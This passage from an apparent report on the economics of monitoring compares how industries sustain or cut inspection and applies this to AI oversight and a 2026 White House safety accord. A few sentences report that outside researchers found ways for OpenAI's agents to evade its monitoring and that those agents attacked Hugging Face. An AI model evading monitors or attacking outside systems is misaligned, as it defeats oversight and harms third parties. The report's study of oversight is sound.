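Four months after the accident, Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff. Only 47% responded favorably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards," according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The FAA was then limiting Boeing to 38 of these airplanes a month, well below the 2018 rate, so the pressure may have been worse before. According to the same memo, the FAA alleged 97 violations by Boeing in a six-week audit, and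 staff in some workshops were still inspecting their own work.

None of these sources separates the pressure of competing with Airbus, Boeing's main rival, from an ordinary wish for higher profits. But the case does show that a company can cut monitoring even when failures are very expensive for it. Boeing sells to airlines that care a great deal about safety, and there had already been two fatal 737 MAX crashes. The argument about the private optimum implies that such a firm should monitor closely, but it assumes that managers know roughly how much a failure will cost and how likely it is.

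### Railcar inspection

Before a freight train leaves a yard, someone has to check every car for defects such as cracked wheels and bad brakes. Railcar mechanics, known as carmen, traditionally do this. Six of the seven largest US freight railroads have adopted precision-scheduled railroading, a strategy of running longer trains with fewer staff and less equipment. According to GAO's *Freight Rail* (2022), the number of equipment-maintenance employees, who include carmen, fell 39.8% between 2011 and 2021.

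Freight traffic also fell, by about 11%, so maintenance staff per ton-mile fell by about a third. Maintenance staff include locomotive mechanics and others who don't inspect railcars, so inspection may have been cut by more or less than that. Rail employees and federal inspectors told GAO that railroads had train crews do more of the checks to make up for having fewer mechanics. The rules allow this if the crews know what to look for, but several people GAO interviewed thought that crews would miss more problems than mechanics would.

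Inspection time may have fallen too. Norfolk Southern allows 90 seconds to inspect a car. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Freight Car Inspection Time Study* (2024) found that carmen averaged 98 seconds per car when federal inspectors were watching and, according to the railroads' own records, 44 seconds on other days.

The faster pace saves one person checking a 100-car train 90 minutes. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $75 of labor, which is very little for a whole train. The railroad benefits mainly from less delay. Federal inspectors described managers demanding to know why a train hadn't left when carmen were still working on it.

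The inspectors found defects on about 14% of the cars that carmen had handled and 17% of the cars that train crews had handled. One inspector described walking behind a carman and finding eight problems on a group of 49 cars, while the carman found about ten more. The inspector wrote that the same yard might report two or three defects in 24 hours on days without a federal visit.

The study has no earlier figures for comparison, so it doesn't establish that inspections used to take longer. Some of the gap may also come from carmen slowing down because someone was watching. Still, a regulator relying only on what it saw on its visits would have thought carmen spent twice as long on each car as they actually did.

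It is unclear whether the cuts caused accidents. Federal Railroad Administration officials told GAO that the safety data for 2011 to 2021 were inconclusive. They had seen short-term increases in accidents at some locations but no clear link to the timing of the new strategy. The railroads said that safety had improved or stayed the same. The agency's officials also pointed out that a neglected defect can take a long time to cause an accident, which would make any harm hard to detect in ten years of data.

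This is only partly a case of competition. Railroads compete with trucks, barges and one another, and rail's share of US freight fell from 35% in 2011 to 27% in 2020. But some customers have no practical alternative to a single railroad, and the industry was becoming more profitable. Operating costs fell from 73% of revenue in 2011 to 62% in 2021, and some railroads had set a target of 60%. Operating profit rose from almost $18 billion to more than $28 billion over the same period.

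Rents let a firm pay for extra monitoring, but they don't ensure that it will. Shleifer's argument implies that firms with growing rents should be the last to cut monitoring, but the railroads cut maintenance staff while their rents grew, presumably because their investors wanted still more.

### AI monitoring so far

Many users of AI agents have stopped approving each action. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly replaced approving every step with watching for problems.

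This is a large cut in human monitoring, but it is weak evidence of erosion, because Anthropic's test of auto mode suggests that step-by-step approval was catching little. Competition probably played some part, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask permission is less attractive than one that doesn't. But the main motive seems to be that people find approving requests tedious, and would stop whether or not they had rivals.

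The clearest case of AI monitoring rules being relaxed is the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and its duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

Supporters argued that firms still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, and that enforcing the rules without them would raise costs and put European firms at a disadvantage. Opponents, including many civil-society groups, saw a concession to industry that would leave people unprotected just as the technology spread. Both sides have a point. The standards were late, but a legislator worried only about standards could have tied the deadline to them without presenting the package as a way to make Europe more competitive.

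The direct saving is modest. The Commission estimated in 2021 that human oversight would cost the user of one high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, so a 16-month delay saves about €6,700 to €10,700. The delay did not remove any monitoring that the law already required, because the duties had never applied. But it gave firms that had prepared early reason to regret doing so, and it encouraged firms facing the next deadline to wait.

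Two leading developers have instead increased their monitoring. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest.

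OpenAI did this in the middle of an intense race, which counts against the view that competition always pushes monitoring down. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face that same summer, so the company had just learned how damaging a failure could be. An outside review had also made the gap known. Before the attack and the review, OpenAI had chosen not to monitor these runs.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. With three labs and Gan's illustrative values, falling six weeks behind would reduce a lab's expected payoff by about 3.8%.

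The true cost was probably much lower, because smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Anthropic itself fell behind by no more than that, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.2% to 0.3%. A profit-seeking lab could accept that for a modest improvement in security. The delay is evidence that developers will pay small one-time costs without a rule requiring it, but it doesn't show whether they would pay large or ongoing ones.

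### The conditions that recur

The cases have several things in common:

| Case | Who pays the monitor | Who is harmed, and when | How outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The driver under test | People who breathe the air, over years | Statistics on millions of tests |
| Credit ratings | The borrower under review | Investors, often years later | Default records |
| Boeing inspections | Boeing | Passengers, airlines and Boeing, rarely | Internal records or an accident |
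| Railcar inspections | The railroad | Railroads, workers and nearby towns, after a delay | Unannounced checks of work records |

When the customer pays the monitor, competition among monitors can directly reward leniency. Outside auditors face this incentive when an AI developer chooses and pays them. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when someone other than the customer chooses and pays pollution auditors. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but few auditors can work for free.

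At Boeing and the railroads, the companies' own managers decided how much inspection was enough, rather than an outside monitor the company had chosen, and those managers had production schedules to meet. Most firms will monitor their AI agents in this way. How much they monitor will probably depend less on who pays the monitor than on when the harm occurs and who suffers it. A manager who cuts monitoring saves money this quarter, while the failure may come years later or harm someone outside the firm.

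Cuts can also be made openly. Legislators debated the Sarbanes-Oxley exemptions and the AI Act delay in public, so opponents could at least argue against them. They can't argue against a cut they don't know about. Railroads can easily hide one because the law requires an inspection of every car but sets no minimum time. A railroad can halve the time spent on each inspection and still record every one as complete.

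A rule that requires human oversight of AI agents has the same weakness if it doesn't specify how much oversight is enough. A reviewer who approves an action after one second leaves the same entry in the log as one who spends five minutes on it, unless the log also records the time.

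## Which monitoring costs have lasted, and why

Other kinds of checking have lasted for decades, often under strong pressure to save money. Insurers pay for some, governments for others, and the inspected firms for others still. Some of this spending has lasted even though the checking has not been worth much.

### Boiler insurance

Steam boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year, selling insurance and inspection together. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards. An owner who refused to make repairs could lose the policy. The company still inspects boilers 160 years later.

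Boiler insurers have traditionally spent a large part of the premium on inspection, often more than they pay in claims. Suppose an owner pays a premium of $3,000 a year, and the insurer spends $1,000 on inspection, pays $1,000 in claims, and uses the remaining $1,000 for other costs and profit. If the boiler costs $200,000 a year to run, inspection adds 0.5% to that cost.

Now suppose that claims would average $3,000 without inspection. An insurer that skipped inspections would have to charge $4,000, so it would lose customers to the insurer that inspects. Competition keeps this kind of monitoring in place because the same firm pays for both the inspection and the damage from an explosion.

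State law did little to support the system for its first four decades. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state adopted detailed boiler rules two years later. Most states now require regular inspections and let insurers' qualified inspectors carry them out. Law and insurance have supported each other since, so it's hard to say how well insurance alone would have held up.

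An insurer of AI agents would have the same incentive, at least for the damage its policy covered. Insurers learned what made boilers fail and how much to charge because hundreds exploded in a typical year in the late nineteenth century, but nobody has that kind of record for AI catastrophes. Insurance should therefore work better for frequent, moderate losses, such as agents corrupting customer records.

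### Inspecting ships in port

A ship must follow the rules of the country whose flag it flies, and that country is responsible for enforcing them. Owners can choose the flag, and registries earn fees from the ships they attract, so a lenient registry gains customers just as a lenient garage does. Many registries also leave inspections to private classification societies, which the owner chooses and pays. From the 1950s onward, much of the world's fleet moved to countries such as Liberia and Panama, where taxes and crew costs were lower and enforcement was often weaker.

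Countries with busy ports bore some of the risk from unsafe ships. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In January 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, in which each promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships calling at its ports. An inspector who finds a serious defect can detain the ship until the owner repairs it.

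The inspections are cheap. If one costs the port authority $2,000 and the ship costs $5 million a year to run, a yearly inspection adds the equivalent of 0.04% to the running cost. The threat of delay provides most of the incentive to comply. A ship that loses $15,000 for every day in port would lose $60,000 in a four-day detention, 30 times the cost of the inspection.

A shipowner can change flags in a few days, but the ship still has to enter Rotterdam to deliver cargo there. The ports also share their inspection results and publish a ranking of flags by how often their ships fail inspections. Ships under badly ranked flags are inspected more often, while since 2011 the safest ships have gone two years or more between routine inspections. Customers of a lenient registry now lose more time to inspections, which gives registries some reason to be stricter.

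In the mid-1990s, about one inspection in ten led to a detention. Recently it has been about one in 25, even though inspectors now focus more on risky ships, which would tend to raise the rate. Some of the worst ships probably moved to routes with weaker inspection, so these figures overstate the improvement in the world's fleet. Still, the system has lasted more than 40 years, and most other regions have copied it.

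### Nuclear safeguards

Since the early 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Inspectors compare a country's accounts with the material on site, and they use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 made IAEA safeguards compulsory for all its members except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

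The safeguards budget is around €160 million (roughly $180 million) a year. The world's reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $135 billion at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, so safeguards cost about 0.13% of the value of the power. The five weapon states generate about two-thirds of that power but receive few inspections. As a share of the value of the other countries' power, the cost is closer to 0.4%. Including operators' own record-keeping would raise both percentages.

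Governments pay for nuclear inspections by a formula based mainly on national income, so a power company can't lower its bill by asking for fewer inspectors. Countries that sell reactors and fuel usually require buyers to accept safeguards. Governments probably support the inspections mostly because they fear their neighbors' bombs, and the inspections cost each government very little.

Member states have still kept the budget tight. From the mid-1980s until 2003, they allowed almost no growth after inflation, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards kept rising. The agency made up some of the difference with better equipment, so spending per ton fell partly because monitoring became more efficient. It is harder to know how much of the fall came from weaker monitoring.

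The worst failure of those years had more to do with access than with money. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, some of it close to buildings they had visited regularly. Their job had been to check the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, but countries can choose whether to accept it. North Korea had expelled the inspectors by the start of 2003 and then announced it was leaving the treaty. Safeguards have lasted partly because governments can refuse the most intrusive parts.

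### Anti-money-laundering checks

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, watch transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. The United States introduced such rules in 1970, and since 1989 the Financial Action Task Force, a body set up by the G7 countries, has spread similar ones to nearly every country. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the costs at 11 American banks. The three smallest spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest spent less than 1%.

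The evidence that the checks reduce crime is weak. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, most likely about 0.2%. The reports may also help detectives or deter some criminals. But governments have had half a century to demonstrate a large effect and haven't, so a monitoring cost can evidently last for decades without anyone knowing whether it is worth paying.

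Penalties keep banks paying for monitoring. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to prosecutors, it had held its compliance budget flat while the bank grew, and had left 92% of its transaction volume outside its automated monitoring for six years. Even if this had saved TD $100 million a year for ten years, the penalty would have been three times the saving. The case also shows that a bank can neglect its monitoring for years before anyone stops it.

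A bank can't easily escape money-laundering checks by moving abroad, because it needs other banks to handle its dollar payments, and those banks have to satisfy American regulators. The checks have also lasted because few politicians want to be seen as making money laundering easier, and opponents can't prove the checks are useless when there is so little evidence on whether they work.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

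An environmental audit rule in the Indian state of Gujarat lasted for years while producing mostly bad information. From 1996, a court order required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three different seasons to measure the plant's air and water pollution. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

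*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. According to the HKS Case Program at Harvard, a group of plant owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme because the regulator, they complained, had never acted on the reports, but they lost in 2010.

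Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 of the plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
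- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

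The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. If plants had been aiming just below the limit, the rechecks would have clustered there too.

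Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the experiment. Even under the new rules, though, auditors still placed 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, while 14% of the rechecks fell there.

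Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, measured about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think the high readings were genuine.

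More honest audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly over it had little reason to clean up.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, because when it began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The parts also seem to depend on each other. A plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the auditor's work, and a plant that could still choose its auditor would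 look for one known to be lenient.

A proper audit cost 45,000 rupees, or about $900, nearly twice the old price. Nearly nine in ten of these plants had less than about $1 million invested. For a plant with $1 million invested, the audit would cost 0.09% of the investment each year, not counting the rechecks. But the plants didn't pay for the audits during the experiment, because the researchers had raised the money for the central fund. The results therefore show that independent audits can work, but provide little evidence of how readily firms would pay for them.

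Gujarat eventually adopted the idea. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the research, the state's pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment for the reform. The change took about three years to go from approval to practice, even with a randomized trial behind it and the regulator as a partner.

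### Comparing the explanations

Four things could explain why these costs lasted: a rule that covers all competitors, enforcement in the market where a firm does business, a payer who bears the loss when checking fails, and firms that profit from the checks. The cases have them in different combinations:

| Case | Rule covers all competitors | Enforcement in the market | Payer bears the loss | Firms profit from the checks |
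|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler insurance | Only later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Port inspection | Yes, within the region | Yes | Partly | Little |
| Nuclear safeguards | Mostly | Partly, through exporters | Yes | Little |
| Anti-money-laundering | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Gujarat audits before 2015 | Yes, for eligible plants | No | No | Yes |

A rule that applies to all firms seems enough to keep them paying for monitoring. Gujarat's plants kept buying audits for years, although neither the plants nor the regulator valued the audits. But the rule didn't stop auditors from competing on price and leniency until many of the audits were worthless.

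I think the quality of the checking depends more on who chooses the inspector. A boiler insurer picks its own inspectors and pays the claims if they miss something. Port authorities and the governments behind the IAEA also appoint the inspectors and bear some of the consequences of failure. In Gujarat, the plants originally chose their own auditors, while the pollution harmed their neighbors. Banks run their own anti-money-laundering checks, and most of the harm from laundering falls on other people. Five cases can't prove this, especially when four of them are well-known systems that have lasted, but the Gujarat experiment supports it because taking the choice of auditor away from the plants was part of what worked.

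Enforcement in the market matters most when firms can move. A ship can change its flag and a bank can shift business abroad, so a rule that applied only at home would push some ships and banks out. A factory can't easily relocate to avoid an inspection.

Firms that sell the checks a rule requires benefit whether or not the checks work, so their support helps keep the rule in place more than it improves it. Accounting firms, for example, supported the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule.

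All five costs are also small. On these rough figures, none is much more than 2% of the cost of the activity, and several are well below 1%, so they are poor evidence on whether firms would keep paying an extra 5% or 10%. Source data verification in clinical trials, which makes up a quarter or more of a trial's cost, is a better precedent for that.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, tests how much a promise can achieve without these supports. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees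 the results.

The original text had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the dates listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
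| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies only have to hire the auditors by the end of December, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is even weaker, because a company can keep it by trying to arrange a meeting. The whole accord is voluntary. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding but also said that AI firms should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

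The accord has only part of the first support, a rule for all competitors. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so rivals such as Microsoft and the Chinese developers have promised nothing under it. A signatory that found the audits too slow could drop them without being fined. California and New York laws impose safety and reporting duties on developers of the most capable models. Those duties would outlast the accord, but they are not equivalent to a federal law requiring every developer to have an independent audit.

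AI has no equivalent of port inspection either. The US government could create one by refusing to buy AI from developers that lack a satisfactory audit. The EU already places obligations on developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever they are based. Either approach would reach developers outside the accord, but a rule tied to sales could miss what happens before a model goes on the market, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

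The accord's weakest point is that, as far as the published terms show, each company can choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat before the reform. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from formal qualifications, but the criticism is right.

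In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others had already proposed that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would help, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still soften a report, hoping to win next year's contract.

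Gujarat stopped letting plants choose their own auditors. Similarly, the six companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign auditors at random, set their fees and have a second team recheck a sample of their work. Random assignment would be difficult because few organizations could audit a frontier developer and the developers would worry about their secrets. Rechecking looks easier. The second team could secretly plant a few known failures in the logs and see whether the auditor found them. The results could also be used to pay auditors for accuracy.

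*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers pay to supervise them. But most brokers can't do business without joining that authority, and the SEC oversees it. A body that AI developers controlled and could leave at will would have much less power over them.

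The accord does have some support from auditing firms, which profit from it and will want their contracts to continue. The government has also put informal pressure on developers. In October the task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That warning could be quite effective while the White House is paying attention, but it may not last past the next election, whereas boiler and port inspections have continued through many changes of government.

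I expect all six companies to hire auditors on time. Even a $50 million audit would cost only 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, and missing a deadline set with the White House would be embarrassing. I'm less sure what would happen after a bad audit. The auditor reports to the company's own directors. The accord doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator, and it doesn't give regulators the power to stop a model's release. In Gujarat, by contrast, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

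## An estimate of the overhead that AI monitoring could sustain

No economy has paid for AI monitoring long enough to show how much it can sustain. The estimates here are this report's own, based on what firms already spend on compliance and on supervising people. Without a law requiring it, firms could probably sustain monitoring at about 5% of AI spending. A national mandate might sustain 9% where firms use AI heavily, and much more where they use it lightly. A mandate shared by competing countries might sustain about 18% even among heavy users.

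### The break-even condition

A firm can keep monitoring without a mandate when

loss that monitoring saves the firm + price premium ≥ *a* × *m*

The right-hand side is the cost gap, and the price premium is the extra amount customers pay for monitored work. All of these quantities must be fractions of the same base, which here is value added, a firm's revenue minus what it buys from other firms. So *a* is AI spending divided by value added.

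Suppose a firm's AI spending is 20% of its value added and its overhead ratio is 10%. The cost gap is then 2% of value added. If monitoring prevents losses worth 6% of AI spending, it saves the firm 1.2% of value added, and customers would have to pay the remaining 0.8%.

Dividing the condition by *a* shows what happens as firms use more AI:

*m* ≤ saved loss as a share of AI spending + premium ÷ *a*

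As AI use grows, the first term stays the same if losses grow in proportion, but the second term shrinks. A premium worth 0.5% of value added pays for 10 percentage points of overhead when *a* is 5%, but only 1 point when *a* is 50%.

Customers also seem unlikely to pay a large premium for monitoring. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost businesses twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that a month after launch, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Fable 5 still brought in about 75% as much money as Sol, so quite a few customers paid double for a better model. But they could see what they were paying for, which is usually not true of monitoring.

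A firm that only breaks even on monitoring does no better than rivals that don't monitor at all. Suppose unmonitored agents would cost a firm 20% of its AI spending, and halving that loss costs 5.1% of AI spending. On the exponential curve used earlier for Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm makes the most money at a monitoring overhead of 7.4%, its private optimum, and breaks even at 18%. At 18%, it would lose to a rival that stopped at 7.4%, because the rival's combined cost of monitoring and remaining losses would be lower by 5.3% of AI spending. The overhead that firms can sustain under hard competition is therefore closer to the private optimum than to the break-even point.

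### Two anchors

Nobody has good data on how much unmonitored agents cost the firms that use them, so the estimate relies on two things firms have paid for over decades.

The low estimate is based on what firms already spend on regulatory compliance. Trebbi and colleagues found that compliance, broadly defined, takes up 3.3% of the average American firm's wages, which is about 2% of value added if wages are 60% of value added. If firms could bear monitoring costs of the same size on top of compliance, the overhead ratio could be 40% where AI spending is 5% of value added, and 4% where it is 50%. Under the strict definition of compliance, these ratios would be 16% and 1.6%.

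The high anchor is human supervision, with 15 supervisors for every 85 other workers, a ratio of about 18%. This ratio is directly comparable with *m*, whatever share of value added a firm spends on AI.

The cost gap for a range of values, as a share of value added, is:

| *m* | AI spending at 5% of value added | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% |
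| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 40% | 2% | 8% | 20% |

Under the compliance anchor, any gap above 2% is too large. Under the supervision anchor, the values in the last two rows are too large, however small the gap. So the "low" anchor allows less monitoring than the "high" one only when AI spending exceeds about 11% of value added, and allows more when spending is below that.

Most firms are far below 11%. According to Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is still tiny next to total enterprise spend*, AI was less than 1% of total spending even for the top quarter of businesses that use Ramp, a payments company. Ramp's figures for October 2026, which 方 (2026), in *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍*, reports, show how uneven the spending is:

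| Firms | AI spending per employee per month | Share of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | $16.32 | 0.1% |
| Top 10% | $801 | 4.8% |
| Top 1% | $10,199 | 61% |

The last column assumes that each employee adds $200,000 of value a year, which is close to the US average. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample, and the top 1% are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and professional firms. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put these firms' AI bills at less than half an engineer's salary when they were $7,449 a month, so they could have reached about two-thirds of that salary by October.

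Ramp estimates that this small group of firms provides about 80% of the revenue of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the AI work that needs monitoring therefore happens at firms where *a* is 50% or more, and where the compliance anchor allows an overhead of only 3% or 4%.

### The estimate under three arrangements

Without a mandate, supervision is the better basis for an estimate, because competing firms hire supervisors voluntarily. But supervisors spend only part of their time checking work. If that part is between a tenth and a half, the 18% ratio falls to roughly 2% to 9%, and 5% is a reasonable figure within that range. This assumes that monitoring at this level pays for itself, as supervision presumably does, and that customers pay no premium for it.

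The comparison with supervision fits autonomous agents better than it fits AI that people use as a tool. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, much like their card spending, and concludes that people still direct and supervise most of it. If so, users' salaries already cover much of the checking, and a firm could check its AI thoroughly while recording an *m* well below 5%. The weekly pattern doesn't prove close supervision, though, because an agent that someone starts on a weekday morning can run unwatched until the evening.

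A mandate in one country removes the cost gap between domestic rivals but leaves one against foreign firms. Compliance costs are the natural basis for estimating how large a gap firms can sustain, since American firms already bear them while trading with the rest of the world. They should be added to the voluntary 5%, because monitoring that pays for itself puts no firm at a disadvantage. This gives a ceiling of 5% + 2% ÷ *a*.

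If all the competing countries have the same mandate and enforce it, no rival can undercut a firm by skipping the monitoring. The limit is then how much overhead customers and voters will tolerate, and the best available guide to that is the full supervision ratio of 18%. If wages are 60% of value added and supervisors earn average pay, supervision costs about 9% of value added. An 18% monitoring overhead costs the same share when AI spending is half of value added, so economies already support oversight on this scale. Where the compliance calculation gives a figure above 18%, the table uses that figure instead.

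| AI spending as a share of value added | No mandate | Mandate in one country | Mandate across competing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | *m* 5%, cost 0.25% | *m* 45%, cost 2.25% | *m* 45%, cost 2.25% |
| 20% | *m* 5%, cost 1% | *m* 15%, cost 3% | *m* 18%, cost 3.6% |
| 50% | *m* 5%, cost 2.5% | *m* 9%, cost 4.5% | *m* 18%, cost 9% |

Each cell gives the highest sustainable overhead ratio and its cost as a share of value added. In the first column, savings offset all of the cost. In the second, they offset part of it, leaving a gap of 2% against foreign rivals. In the last, everyone bears the cost and there is no gap.

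The 5% is a rough guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Firms whose agents' mistakes mostly harm strangers might do almost no monitoring.

The compliance figure behind the second column is the best measured of the inputs, but it is what firms have paid, not the most they could pay. It also overstates the disadvantage they have borne. Foreign firms have compliance costs too, so American firms have never borne the whole 2% as a disadvantage, and firms would do some of this compliance work without any law. On the other hand, hospitals and restaurant chains have few foreign rivals, so a national mandate would work nearly as well for them as an international one.

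The last column is the weakest, because no group of countries has imposed a similar measure on AI. The price increase looks bearable, though. According to 方, the average price of tokens fell 21% during 2026, so AI with an 18% overhead would still cost 7% less than unmonitored AI did before that fall.

### The national scale

The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend $4 trillion on AI in 2027, 47.5% more than in 2026, which implies spending of about $2.7 trillion in 2026. World GDP in 2026 is about $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses forecasts from the International Monetary Fund. AI spending is therefore about 2.1% of world GDP. If we assume that half of this spending takes place in the United States, US AI spending is about 4.1% of US GDP.

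| *m* | World cost | Share of world GDP | US cost | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $135 billion | 0.1% | $68 billion | 0.2% |
| 18% | $490 billion | 0.4% | $240 billion | 0.7% |

These cost figures are probably too high. More than half of the $2.7 trillion is for infrastructure such as servers, which will run for years. The total also includes some money twice, since a developer buys servers and then sells the AI that runs on them. In May, Gartner (2026) wrote that technology vendors and the largest cloud companies dominated the spending and that other businesses had yet to spend much.

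A narrower base is the $64 billion that Gartner (2026) forecast in July for AI models and the platforms for building on them. An 18% overhead on that would be under $12 billion, or less than 0.01% of world GDP. This base is too small because it leaves out the computing power developers use for their own research and most of the AI built into other software. Even on the larger base, monitoring would cost less than 1% of GDP, so competition between firms will limit it long before national income does.

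### What monitoring would be worth

What an economy can sustain may be far less than what it ought to pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a society should spend to make human extinction from AI less likely. The model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption and reducing a risk that arrives once, at the end of about ten years. The person keeps spending until another dollar would cost as much in enjoyment now as it is worth in expected future life. At that point

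*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

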